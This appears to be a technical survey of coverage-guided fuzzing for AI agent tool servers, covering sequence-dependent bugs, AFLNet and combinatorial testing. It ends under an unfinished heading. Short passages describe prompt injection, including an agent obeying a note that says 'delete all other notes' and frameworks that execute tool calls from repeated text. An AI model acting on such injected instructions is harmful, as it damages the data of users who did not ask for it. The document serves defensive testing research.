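# Coverage-guided fuzzing of AI agent tool servers: do combinations of tool calls reveal bugs that single calls miss?

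## Tool servers, coverage-guided fuzzing and the meaning of a combination

An AI agent is a language model with access to software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, reading a file or sending a message. The model writes a structured request, and the application around it passes the request to a separate program, called a tool server, which does the work and returns a result. Each function the server offers is a tool. The common standard for this exchange is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which defines how an AI application discovers and calls functions in another program. The project's July release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits.

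A tool server is ordinary software that AI agents call, so testers can look for its bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour. Tests usually make one call, check the result and start over, but agents seldom stop at one call. An agent tidying notes may create, rename, search and delete them, and each call can change what the next one finds. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, fuzzed the tools of 273 MCP servers one tool at a time. They write that some bugs may need several valid calls in a row, and they leave those to future work.

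Do combinations of tool calls reveal security bugs that single calls miss, and do they reveal enough of them to justify the extra testing? The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of calls. A server with 20 tools offers 20 choices for a single call, 400 for an ordered pair and 8,000 for a series of three, not counting the choice of arguments.

### One call from description to result

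Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as its example. The application first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. The schema for `get_weather` lists one required argument, `location`, a string that the server describes as a city name or zip code.

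The application shows all this to the model. Suppose the user asks about New York. The model picks `get_weather` and writes "New York" as the location, and the application sends a `tools/call` request with that name and argument. The server runs the matching function and returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy) with a flag, `isError`, set to false. The application adds the text to the model's input, and the model continues.

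The schema in this example constrains little beyond the shape of the argument. It accepts any string as a location, including a very long one or one containing shell commands, which could run if the tool inserts the string into a command line. The specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but nothing in the exchange confirms that they do.

The model writes the string, using material that other people may have supplied. Ananto and colleagues assume an attacker who can influence the user's prompt, the content that the agent retrieves, or the output of other tools, so a web page that the agent read two calls earlier may supply the string. They also found that six agent frameworks execute a tool call when the model merely repeats text in the format of one. They conclude that a server should treat every argument as potentially hostile, even when it fits the schema.

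Some bugs found on this assumption may be hard to reach in practice, because models may often refuse or garble hostile text. This affects how much a bug matters in a server that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests from one application. It is less important for servers on a network, where an attacker may be able to bypass the model. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide from the security company PortSwigger, points out that an MCP server is a web API and accepts requests from any client that can send them.

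### The coverage-guided loop

The simplest fuzzers send random bytes, and most of these inputs fail the program's first check. Coverage-guided grey-box fuzzing improves on this by measuring which code each input executes. The survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) places grey-box fuzzers between black-box fuzzers, which use no information about the program's internals, and white-box fuzzers, which analyze its full semantics. Grey-box fuzzers use only partial and imperfect information, such as coverage, so they can try far more inputs than white-box fuzzers.

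The loop starts from seeds, which are inputs that people usually write by hand. A seed for the weather tool could be "New York". *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025) describes the next steps in AFL++, one of the most widely used fuzzers. The fuzzer picks a seed, favouring short ones and ones it has used less, and decides how many variants to make of it, from 16 to many thousands. It makes each variant by applying a sequence of small random changes, usually 2 to 16. There are 32 kinds of change, ranging from flipping one bit to deleting a whole block. The fuzzer then runs the program on the variant and records the coverage. If the variant reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds and will mutate it further. Otherwise it discards the variant.

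Fuzzing also needs a harness and an oracle. The harness is the code that feeds generated inputs to the program under test. For a tool server, it might turn a string of bytes into the arguments of a call. The oracle is the rule for deciding whether an execution revealed a bug. AFL++ usually treats a crash as a potential bug and saves the input for a human to inspect.

A small function shows why the coverage measurement makes such a difference. Let `s` be four characters long, with 256 possible values for each character:

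```python
def check(s):
    if s[0] == "b":
        if s[1] == "a":
            raise Exception("bug")
```

A fuzzer that sends random strings passes both conditions on average once in 65,536 (256 × 256) tries. A guided fuzzer might start with the seed `good` and use a single naive mutation, which replaces one randomly chosen character with a random value. The chance of changing the first character to "b" is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. The resulting string, `bood`, executes the second condition for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps it. From `bood`, the chance of reaching `baod` and the exception is again 1 in 1,024. Reaching the exception from `good` takes about 2,000 tries on average if the fuzzer works only on its newest seed, and about 3,000 if it divides its tries evenly between the two seeds.

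The arithmetic follows *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, from the university course SWEN90006, which uses an example with four characters to match. A blind fuzzer has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching all four on each attempt, while a guided fuzzer needs thousands of mutations. Each extra character multiplies the expected number of blind attempts by 256 but adds only one stage to the guided search.

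Even with these stages, a coverage-guided fuzzer may not reach the bug. The Fuzzing Book's chapter *Greybox Fuzzing* ran a function with four nested conditions on 30,000 inputs from each kind of fuzzer. Blind mutation reached two of the function's five statements. Coverage feedback reached four, by way of the seeds `good`, `bo`, `baof` and `bad4u`, but the run ended one condition short of the exception. As SWEN90006 explains, the stages disappear if the program compares all four characters in one step, because every wrong string then executes the same code, and the guided fuzzer does no better than a random one. One remedy, described in Google's *How the Atheris Python Fuzzer Works* (2020), is to intercept comparisons inside a running Python program and report them to the fuzzing engine, which can then work towards a match.

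The two nested conditions in the example could also be two calls, where the first stores something that makes the second fail. Whether feedback can guide a fuzzer through both depends on what the harness treats as one input. If an input encodes one call and the server restarts after each input, the effect of the first call is lost before the second arrives. If an input encodes a list of calls, the fuzzer can keep a list whose last call got further into the code than any before it.

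A harness built for single calls may accidentally find a bug that needs two. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the engine underneath Atheris, runs in the same process as the code under test, according to its documentation, and Atheris calls the harness repeatedly without a restart. Data from earlier inputs can therefore remain in memory. The harness may then save only the second call, which will not reproduce the failure by itself.

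### Why a crash is a poor oracle for tools

*NIFuzz* (2025), a paper on detecting information leaks with a fuzzer, notes that fuzzers can commonly distinguish only between a successful run and a crash. This works fairly well for C and C++ programs. Many of their worst bugs are memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and developers can compile in checks, called sanitizers, that force a crash when such an error occurs. Python and JavaScript manage memory automatically, so a tool written in either language will rarely contain that kind of mistake in its own code. That leaves the fuzzer to look for exceptions, which Python raises when something has gone wrong. According to Google, Atheris by default runs its harness until a crash or an exception occurs.

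For a tool server, that rule produces both false alarms and missed bugs. Some exceptions are correct behaviour, such as when a function rejects a nonsensical date. Many exceptions never appear as crashes, because Model Context Protocol has servers report a failed tool run as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, so that the model can read the message and try again. Executions that should alarm a tester can also finish without any error. Ananto and colleagues describe a file tool that is documented as limited to one folder but accepts a path outside it, opens the file and returns normally. The same gap exists in browser fuzzing, where memory sanitizers cannot detect logic bugs, according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

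Some large-scale evidence fits this picture, but it is inconclusive. In *Does Programming Language Matter?*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026) analysed 61,444 bugs from 559 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source code. Python had the lowest median rate of the six languages they compared, at 0.014 bugs per build. Its 41 projects yielded 769 bugs, against 47,128 from 264 C++ projects. The comparison excluded JavaScript because only two of its projects qualified. A weak oracle could explain Python's low rate, but so could smaller programs, since the median Python project had about 26,000 lines of code and the median C++ project about 126,000. The counts also omit any bugs that were triggered but not detected.

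A better oracle checks what the tool does. In security testing, a "sink" is an operation, such as running a command or opening a file, that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input. The JavaScript fuzzer documented in Vitiate's *Vulnerability Detectors* detects command injection, in which attacker-controlled text ends up in a command, by hooking the functions that start other programs. Another of its detectors copies JavaScript's built-in prototypes before each run and compares them afterwards, which catches damage that no return value would show. Ananto and colleagues go further and select the checks from each tool's description, an approach known as a semantic oracle.

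### Three meanings of "combination"

The word "combination" has several meanings, and a tester who confuses them will look for the wrong bugs. A notes server might have the tools `create_note`, `read_note`, `search_notes`, `delete_note` and `export_note`.

An **argument combination** is a set of values that matter together within one call. For example, `search_notes` might accept a `from` date and a `to` date. Each date is valid by itself, but if `from` falls after `to`, the function computes a negative number of days and fails. A single call triggers this failure, and a fuzzer that varies both dates will soon find it. Schemas can rule out some bad combinations in advance because the 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol lets them contain conditional rules, such as requiring a `to` date whenever there is a `from` date. Standard JSON Schema still can't require one date to precede the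 other, so the server's code has to check the order.

A **call sequence** is a series of calls made in order to a server whose state they change. State is whatever earlier calls leave behind that affects later ones. For example, an agent creates a note, deletes it and then searches for a word it contained. The server has deleted the note but left its text in the search index, so the search returns something the user believed was gone. The arguments to all three calls are ordinary, and the result would be correct if the search came before the deletion.

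A **tool chain** is a sequence of tools used by an agent, in which the output of one becomes the input of the next. For example, an agent reads a note with one tool and passes the text to `translate_text`, a tool on another server, which fails because the note contains an emoji. The translation server keeps no state between calls, so sending it the same text directly would cause the same failure in one call.

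Most of the confusion between sequences and chains arises because they overlap. When `create_note` returns an identifier that `read_note` requires, data passes from one tool to the next, and the server's stored notes also change. A tester can find out which of the two matters for a given bug by sending the last call, with exactly the same arguments, to a fresh copy of the server. If it still fails, the earlier calls only delivered the input. If it works properly, the state they left behind was part of the cause. A study that counts flaws "across multiple tools" may therefore include many chains whose last call would have failed alone.

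The order of calls cannot matter on a stateless server, which handles each request without keeping anything from earlier ones. *ComplexMCP* (2026), which tests agents on interdependent tools, separates these servers from the rest. Its examples include a mathematics server with tools for addition, square roots and medians. Searching such a server for sequence bugs would be wasted effort, provided that it really is stateless.

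### What makes a bug sequence-dependent

A bug is sequence-dependent if no single call can trigger it from the server's fresh starting state, while some series of calls can.

Let s₀ be the fresh state. Running a call c in state s produces a result and a new state, and the oracle for the bug, O(s, c), is 1 if that execution broke the rule and 0 otherwise. The bug is sequence-dependent if O(s₀, c) = 0 for every possible call c, but there is a series of calls c₁, …, cₙ, with n at least 2, for which O(s′, cₙ) = 1, where s′ is the state reached from s₀ after the first n − 1 calls.

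A million single calls that fail to trigger a bug do not prove that it is sequence-dependent, because the next call might have triggered it. Proving it requires somebody to read the code, or at least understand the cause well enough to explain why no single call could trigger the bug. Comparisons between test tools usually show only that a particular single-call tester missed a particular bug in the time it had.

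The next bug is harder to classify as sequence-dependent or not. Suppose `export_note` writes a note to a file and is supposed never to replace an existing file, but a faulty check lets it overwrite any file of the same name. One call does the damage, but only if the file already exists.

Whether the bug requires a combination of calls depends on the starting state. If the server comes with a sample file in its export folder, a single call can overwrite it. If the folder starts out empty, triggering the bug takes two calls, one to export a note and another to export a second note under the same name. If the fault affects only a type of file that none of the server's tools can create, no series of calls will trigger it from an empty folder. The bug then depends on the server's surroundings, and a tester has to prepare the disk by hand.

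So the label describes a bug together with a starting state, and it depends on what "fresh" means. A sensible definition is the state after normal installation and configuration, before the first tool call. This is still open to argument, because people usually point a file server at a folder of their own documents, whereas a tester tends to run it in an empty sandbox. The overwriting bug needs one call in the first setting and two in the second. Filling the sandbox with typical files beforehand can turn some sequence-dependent bugs into single-call ones, which takes much less work than searching through orders of calls. The count also depends on tool design. If a tool accepts a list of edits and applies them one after another, a single call already contains a sequence.

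It also helps to separate the calls that trigger a bug from the requests needed to detect it. Several checks in *Exposed by Design* (2026), an assessment of internet-facing MCP servers, rely on one crafted request and its reply. Another check requests the list of tools, waits 30 seconds or calls an arbitrary tool, requests the list again, and reports any change that the server did not announce. The current specification forbids the list from changing as a side effect of another request on the connection. If one tool call does change the list, that call triggered the fault and the second listing only exposed it. By the definition above, this is a single-call bug, even though its oracle must compare two listings.

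Testers who look only at returned text will misclassify or miss such cases. *ProbeID* (2026), a method for verifying a tool's identity, compares the output, the reported status and any observed change in state after a call. In the deleted-note example, an oracle that inspected the search index would catch the leftover text right after the deletion, one call sooner than an oracle that relied on a search to return it. The bug would still be sequence-dependent, since an empty server has no note to delete.

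### Fuzzing the server and red-teaming the agent

Red-teaming an agent and fuzzing a tool server both involve hostile input. Red-teaming tests whether an attacker can talk the model into a harmful action, while fuzzing bypasses the model and tests what the server's code does when it receives a harmful call. Ananto and colleagues describe their testing as starting where attacks on the model end.

On the notes server, the leftover text in the search index is a bug in the code, whether or not a language model uses the server. If an agent reads a note containing the sentence "delete all other notes" and obeys, the tool `delete_note` has worked as described. The failure is in the agent's behaviour, so fuzzing the server would not find it. Fixing the search index or making the model more cautious would solve only one of these two problems.

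Some faults don't fit neatly under either red teaming or fuzzing. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a test system focused on weaknesses in tool servers, traces many failures to interface mistakes, such as missing server-side validation and policies stated only in a tool description. Suppose the description of `read_note` includes the rule "use only for the current user's notes", but no code enforces it. A red team would record that the model ignored the rule, while a fuzzer would detect the violation only if someone had built the rule into its oracle.

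Order also matters on the agent's side. Single-call red-teaming evaluates each tool call, or each attempt to provoke one, in isolation. An agent could pass when it reads a private note and pass again when it sends a message to a stranger, without the test detecting that the message contained the note. Both servers may have worked correctly throughout. In that case, the sequence of calls caused the harm, but neither server has a sequence-dependent bug for a fuzzer to find.

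## How many steps failures in ordinary software need

Some of the best evidence on how many steps a bug takes comes from large storage and data-processing systems, whose developers keep public records of failures and fixes. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 failures from five of them: Cassandra, HBase, Redis, Hadoop MapReduce and the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS). They included only failures that developers had rated major or worse, and excluded those where the same person reported the problem and took on the fix, to filter out failures in test systems. Two people examined each failure separately, and the team reproduced 73 by hand.

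### Events in distributed systems

Yuan and colleagues worked out the minimum number of input events needed to trigger each failure. One event was enough for 23% of the failures, while 50% needed two, 17% needed three, 5% needed four and 5% needed more than four. So 77% needed more than one event, but 90% needed no more than three. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event, or about two-thirds of the whole sample (0.77 × 0.88 ≈ 0.68).

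One HDFS failure took three events. HDFS stores files as blocks and keeps copies of each block on several machines. With only one storage machine running, a user uploads a block, and the coordinating machine puts version 100 on a list of blocks that need another copy. The user then appends to the block, which becomes version 101, but the list still has version 100. When a second storage machine starts, the coordinating machine sends the first a request to copy version 100 to it. The first machine no longer has that version, so the request fails each time and the block never gets its second copy. Uploading, appending and adding a machine each work on their own.

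These events are only loosely comparable to tool calls. The most common one was starting a service, which 58% of the failures required. Client writes were necessary in 32% and client reads in 13%, so at least 55% of the failures needed neither and depended on things like configuration changes and machines dropping off the network. A tool server is already running and configured when its first call arrives, so a failure that requires a service start and then a write would be a single-call bug in a tool server. The 77% figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of tool-server bugs that need several calls.

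Two later studies from the University of Waterloo counted events in failures that involve a network partition, a fault that cuts some machines off from others. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) examined 136 failures in 25 systems. *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning* (Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2020) focused on partitions that leave some machines able to reach both sides, and analysed 51 failures in 12 systems. Both studies count the partition itself as one event.

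| Minimum events | Yuan and colleagues | Alquraan and colleagues | Alfatafta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 13.9% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 17% | 42.6% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 5% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| More than 4 | 5% | 16.9% | 31.4% |

The share of failures that need at most three events falls from 90% to 69% and then to 55%. Some of this drop must come from the choice of failures, since they all start from a fault that these systems were designed to survive. The last column also has only 51 cases. Still, treating three steps as a general limit would be a mistake.

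Alquraan and colleagues found that order mattered in every failure with more than one event, but the events often followed patterns that make testing easier. In 84% of the sequences, the partition came first. In about 28%, the order of the remaining events made no difference, and in 27% the events followed a natural order, such as locking something before unlocking it.

More recent evidence is thinner. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests debugging agents on 60 distributed-system bugs, classes 31.7% of its bugs as protocol and recovery failures, where correctness depends on rules that must hold over several steps, and 16.7% as crashes triggered by an input. It does not count the events each failure needs. Because a benchmark is not a random sample, these shares are also weak evidence of how common such bugs are.

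### Values that must coincide

Separate research covers what the first section called argument combinations. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large data-management system under development at NASA and counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is set to high and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

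*Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, lists the NASA results alongside those for other systems. The table shows the percentage of failures that a given number of values or fewer could trigger.

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
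| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security software | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers planted the errors in the last row, while those in the other rows occurred naturally. The medical figures come from the 109 of 342 device recalls that described the failure in enough detail.

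The numbers may be low because a single decision in a program seldom depends on many variables. NIST counted the variables in 7,685 branching expressions from aircraft software and found that 74% contained only one and 94% no more than two. The low numbers have held up fairly well. Tutorial slides from SBA Research (2019) add data sets, including one for the MySQL database, and still report no failure that needed more than six values. However, *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) concluded that testing every combination of four values might not be enough for train-control software, and suggested that tests should also account for timing and the system's state.

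If a few values trigger nearly every failure, a tester can cover all the small combinations without trying every complete input. A covering array is a list of tests that does this. Suppose `search_notes` has three on/off options:

| Test | Match case | Whole words | Include archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of settings, so four tests cover every pair, whereas testing every combination takes eight. With ten on/off options, 13 tests cover every combination of settings for any three options, compared with 1,024 tests for all possible inputs. So few tests are enough because each one covers one combination for each of the 120 groups of three options.

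Random inputs also cover these combinations but need more tests. For ten parameters with four values each, NIST gives 151 tests for a covering array and more than 900 for random generation. A fuzzer that makes thousands of calls a minute can run the extra tests quickly. Arguments that accept free text are harder for either method, because somebody must first reduce the possible strings to a few representative values.

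### From values to orders

Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that their method might work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) extended the method with sequence covering arrays, which are sets of tests that each run every event once. For any chosen number of events, every possible order of those events appears in at least one test, with other events allowed in between. Two tests cover every ordered pair, one running the events forwards and the other backwards. For 50 events, 34 tests cover every order of every three events, and 214 cover every order of every four.

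Testers first used the technique on a confidential system with a laptop and several peripherals that had to be connected by hand. Tests covering every order of three events exposed several errors that no pair of events could explain. But half of the 12 generated tests were invalid because they ran a scan before opening the application that performs it, so the testers had to rearrange them.

A tool server would have the same problem, because many generated orders would try to read a note before creating it or delete it before a later call could use it. Each event also runs only once, so the tester would have to list two exports under the same name as separate events to trigger the overwriting bug in `export_note`.

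Reordering the same calls can also expose a bug. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) describes six tests of an imaginary file system that cover every pair of input values. The file system has a bug that appears when a program fills a file from the beginning and then tries to write again from the end. The six tests miss this bug in their listed order but expose it if the third and fourth tests are swapped.

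They also prove that covering every ordered series of s combinations requires s complete covering arrays, one after another. In this small example, two arrays make 12 tests, which cover all 576 ordered pairs of two-value combinations. That is a small number of tests, but a real server has many tools, and each takes different arguments.

### Short sequences in a large space

Let a be the number of argument settings that a tester considers for each tool. A server with 50 tools then has (50 × a)ⁿ sequences of n calls. The times below assume a harness that runs 100 sequences per second.

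| Settings per tool | Single calls | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples | Time for all triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 21 minutes |
| 10 | 500 | 250,000 | 125 million | 14 days |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 2.5 billion | 125 trillion | 40,000 years |

A bug can therefore take few steps to trigger even when the right steps are very hard to find. Yuan and colleagues worked out the minimum number of events from the failure report, the discussion and the patch. A tester has none of these and must choose three events from everything the system can do. The details of those events must also be right. In the HDFS failure, the user must append to the same block that is waiting for a copy, and must do it before the second machine starts.

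More encouragingly, the same study found that 74% of the failures always occur given the right sequence of events, and that developers could reproduce 77% with a unit test, a small automated test of one part of a program. The failures depended on which operations ran, in what order and on which object, and none depended on particular contents in the user's data. A fuzzer can therefore skip much of the search space by reusing the same object across calls. Established fuzzers such as AFLNet, syzkaller and RESTler narrow the search further by starting from recorded exchanges or by passing returned identifiers to later calls.

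Coverage feedback could help too, if each correct step reaches new code, as with the nested conditions in the first section. With 500 choices per call, building a particular sequence of three calls would then take about 1,500 tries on average instead of 125 million. Feedback fails when a necessary step reaches no new code. The append in the HDFS example may run exactly the same code as a harmless append and leave behind only an outdated number on a list. A fuzzer that measures only code coverage would then have no basis for keeping that sequence.

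### What carries over to tool servers

These studies mostly describe reliability failures, which someone noticed because a system crashed, hung, slowed down or lost data. A bug like the one in the first section, where a file tool quietly opened a path outside its folder, might never be reported. An attacker can also deliberately arrange a sequence of events that would rarely occur in normal use, so a sequence's rarity offers less protection against attack than against accident.

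NIST includes one set of security flaws, 3,045 publicly reported vulnerabilities that let an attacker make a service unavailable. A single value was enough to trigger 93% of them, and none needed more than three. This result favours simple tests, but the set covers only one kind of vulnerability. NIST also counted values rather than calls, so a flaw in the 93% could still depend on state left by an earlier request.

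The age of the software probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. Yuan's five systems had already been through unit tests, deliberate error injection and automated code analysis, which should have removed many of the simpler bugs. NIST says of its own data that as developers fix failures, those that remain may require more values to coincide. A young tool server should then have a larger share of bugs that one call can trigger. But when Kuhn and colleagues compared development projects with products already in use, the failures in the development projects were harder to trigger. They had expected the opposite, though the products differed in much more than age.

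## AFLNet: fuzzing network servers with sequences of messages

If many failures take two or three steps to trigger, a fuzzer needs a way to find the right steps. Developers of fuzzers for network servers faced this problem before tool servers existed, because many network servers, such as those that store files or stream video, do little until a client has sent several messages in the right order. AFLNet, which Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury introduced in *AFLNET* (2020), adapts AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, to such servers. Researchers have since tested AFLNet's parts separately, so there is fairly good evidence on which of them a sequence fuzzer needs.

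### Why one message cannot pass a login

*AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) uses as its example a short session with LightFTP, a small server for the File Transfer Protocol (FTP). Every FTP reply carries a three-digit response code.

| Message | Purpose | Response code |
|---|---|---|
| `USER foo` | give a user name | 331, password required |
| `PASS foo` | give the password | 230, logged in |
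| `MKD demo` | create a directory | 257, created |
| `CWD demo` | move into it | 250, completed |
| `STOR test.txt` | upload a file | 150, then 226 |
| `LIST` | list the files | 150, then 226 |
| `QUIT` | end the session | 221 |

A fuzzer that sends one message per run can send `MKD demo`, but the server replies with code 530, "not logged in", and never runs the code that creates directories. Mutating the message doesn't help, because logging in takes two messages, `USER foo` and then `PASS foo`. Sending them in separate runs doesn't work either. As Daniele explains in *Is Stateful Fuzzing Really Challenging?* (2024), AFL and the fuzzers based on it restart the program after every message, so the user name is gone by the time the password arrives.

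Testers could work around this by writing a harness that logs in and then starts an ordinary fuzzer, but they had to choose each state worth testing and write the opening messages for it. A harness that tests only the code for one message also misses faults in how several messages relate. They could also put the whole session into one file and let the fuzzer mutate it as a single input. The fuzzer is then as likely to change the login as anything after it, and one wrong character in the password wastes the rest of the session.

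### From a recorded session to a new one

AFLNet starts from recordings of real sessions. A person uses an ordinary client while a packet sniffer, a program that copies network traffic, records the exchange. AFLNet discards the server's replies and splits the client's side into messages, which requires a rule for where each message begins and ends. In FTP, each message starts with a known command and ends with a line break. Meng and colleagues needed only 200 lines of C to split messages and read response codes for four protocols.

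AFLNet then replays the messages one at a time and records the response codes. It uses each code as the name of a server state, so the server is in state 331 after `USER foo` and in state 230 after `PASS foo`. It builds a graph of these states and the transitions between them, and extends the graph whenever a new state or transition appears.

Next, AFLNet picks a state to work on. It favours states that few mutated sequences have reached, that it has seldom picked, and that have led to new coverage before. If it picks 331, it takes a seed that reaches this state and divides it into three parts. The prefix, `USER foo`, brings the server to the state, and AFLNet leaves it unchanged. AFLNet mutates the middle part, `PASS foo`. The suffix is everything from `MKD demo` onwards.

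AFLNet can change bytes in the middle part, as AFL would, or it can replace, insert, duplicate or delete whole messages, using a pool of messages from earlier sessions. It then sends all three parts in order. It includes the suffix, despite the extra time, because Pham and colleagues had noticed that the effect of a changed message may appear only in a later reply. The deleted note that turns up in a later search is a bug of this kind.

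Suppose the mutation produces `PASS bar`. The login fails, and the server replies with 530 to this command and every later one until `QUIT`. AFLNet keeps this sequence as a new seed because no earlier sequence produced state 530. It keeps any sequence that produces a new state or transition, or that executes a new branch, meaning an outcome of a decision in the code that no earlier input reached.

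Finally, AFLNet closes the connection and stops the server, so that the next sequence starts from the same state. According to *SnapFuzz* (2022), which describes a faster successor, users also have to write clean-up scripts that restore the server's files. Without such a script, the directory `demo` would still exist in the next run, and `MKD demo` would fail.

The current version of AFLNet relies on states less than described above. It normally takes seeds in AFL's usual order and starts choosing them by state only after some time without new discoveries.

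### Early results

Pham and colleagues compared AFLNet with AFLNWE, a version of AFL that sends its input over the network without splitting it into messages. They ran each fuzzer 20 times, for 24 hours each time. On LightFTP, AFLNet covered 121% more branches. On Live555, a video-streaming server, the difference was about 3% and not statistically significant. They attributed the smaller difference to Live555's shorter message sequences and smaller number of useful states.

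The large gain on LightFTP may have a simpler explanation. *InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026) points out that AFLNWE sends its whole input in one transmission, and that LightFTP treats everything it receives at once as a single command. AFLNWE therefore probably never logged in. If so, the 121% gain measures the benefit of sending messages separately and is almost no evidence that tracking states helps.

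AFLNet found four vulnerabilities in Live555. AFLNWE found three of these, taking between 3 and 44 minutes longer on average, but missed CVE-2019-7314. A client normally sends Live555 one message to set up a stream and another to play it. If the set-up message contained a certain optional field, the server went straight to its playing state. This was harmless alone, but a second message could then make the server read memory that it had already released. An attacker had to send both messages to trigger this serious bug, so it depends on the sequence.

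A fuzzer that followed the written standard would not have tried this route, because the standard doesn't include the shortcut. AFLNet produced it by random mutation, kept the sequence and developed it further. It may not have needed its graph of states to do so. A comment in Live555's source code, at the line that handles the shortcut, suggests that the shortcut has its own code, so branch coverage might have been enough reason to keep the sequence.

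### What state feedback adds to code coverage

Meng and colleagues tested this more directly by switching off parts of AFLNet. They ran each version ten times for 24 hours on 12 servers from Natella's benchmark, *ProFuzzBench* (2021).

Tracking server states helps the fuzzer when code coverage is unavailable. On six of the 12 servers, a version that used only response codes as feedback covered significantly more branches than one with no feedback. It reached similar coverage about six times faster on OpenSSH and about four times faster on TinyDTLS. The feedback made almost no difference on the remaining four servers, including DCMTK, a medical-imaging server on which the fuzzer identified only three states.

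When the fuzzer already used code coverage as feedback, adding state feedback increased the number of covered branches by an average of 0.01%. The change ranged from 2.4% fewer branches on LightFTP to 1.4% more on Bftpd, another FTP server. The fuzzer recorded many more state transitions with state feedback. On OpenSSH, the number rose from about 94 to more than 30,000, but branch coverage fell by 1.1%.

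Choosing seeds by state did little for code coverage either. AFLNet's mixed strategy covered 0.5% fewer branches on average than a version that ignored states when choosing seeds, and 1.7% more than a version that chose only by state. *Stateful protocol fuzzing with statemap-based reverse state selection* (Liu, Shen and Zhou, 2024) describes a fuzzer that first chooses a seed for its code coverage and then chooses a state. That fuzzer covered 12.5% more transitions between blocks of code than AFLNet and found 50% more unique crashes. But it also used shorter sequences and ran 40% faster, so the new selection order may not explain all of the improvement.

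The experiment by Meng and colleagues is strong evidence that response codes don't help AFLNet reach much new code. Every version in the comparison sent sequences of messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether sequences are useful. It also measured coverage rather than bugs. Response codes could help with steps that may run no new code, such as the append in the HDFS failure, but only if the codes change when the relevant state changes.

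### When one code stands for several states

Response codes often don't distinguish between different server states. *State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact on The Performance* (Liu, Pham and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an FTP command that lists all files matching a pattern. In one session, the client logs in and sends the command when there are no files to list. In another, it first creates a directory and uploads a file. The second session is a better place to fuzz the command because the pattern-matching code has more to do. But the server returns 250 after both a successful listing and a successful upload, so AFLNet treats the two situations as one state.

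They first tested AFLNet's three ways of choosing a state: at random, in turn, or by favouring promising states. On six servers, with five runs of 24 hours each, the final coverage of the three methods differed by no more than 1.2%, so choosing at random worked about as well as the rule designed to favour promising states.

Liu and colleagues then built a version that identifies a state by the whole series of response codes since the start of the session. They tried it on ten hard-to-reach parts of the pattern-matching code in ProFTPD, with 50 runs of 12 hours. It at least doubled the chance of reaching each part, and for one part the share of successful runs rose from 2% to 20%. Coverage of the server as a whole, however, rose by less than 2.5% on two servers, did not change significantly on three and fell by 22% on OpenSSH.

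The ten hard cases are arguably more relevant to finding sequence-dependent bugs than the averages are. Several of them depend on state left by an earlier message, and they make up too little of the server's code to affect its total coverage.

*STATEAFL* (Natella, 2021) drops response codes. Some protocols, such as TLS, don't have them, and they can mislead where they exist, because a web server may return 200 both for a request that only reads data and for one that changes it. StateAFL instead adds code at compilation to track the server's memory. After each request and reply, it takes a snapshot of the data that outlasts the exchange, such as the login status or the current directory. It gives similar snapshots the same identifier, which it treats as a state. This requires the server's source code, but not a separate parser for each protocol's response codes.

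*APFuzz* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that StateAFL covered 0.3% fewer branches than AFLNet on average across 13 servers. That average includes a 42% gain on the mail server Exim. Without Exim, StateAFL covered about 4% fewer branches than AFLNet.

Another approach is to watch the program variables in which developers store the current state. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (2022) describes SGFuzz, which adds this to libFuzzer. SGFuzz reproduced known stateful bugs more than 155 times faster than AFLNet but only about twice as fast as plain libFuzzer. Plain libFuzzer, which doesn't track states, must therefore have been some 75 times faster than AFLNet, so most of SGFuzz's advantage over AFLNet came from something other than state tracking, most likely faster execution.

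The same paper reports that four in five of the bugs reported in its test programs were stateful. But all the programs were protocol implementations, where even a simple bug may be reachable only after a login or handshake. A tool server that receives its credentials during configuration has no such barrier between tool calls.

### How much slow resets matter

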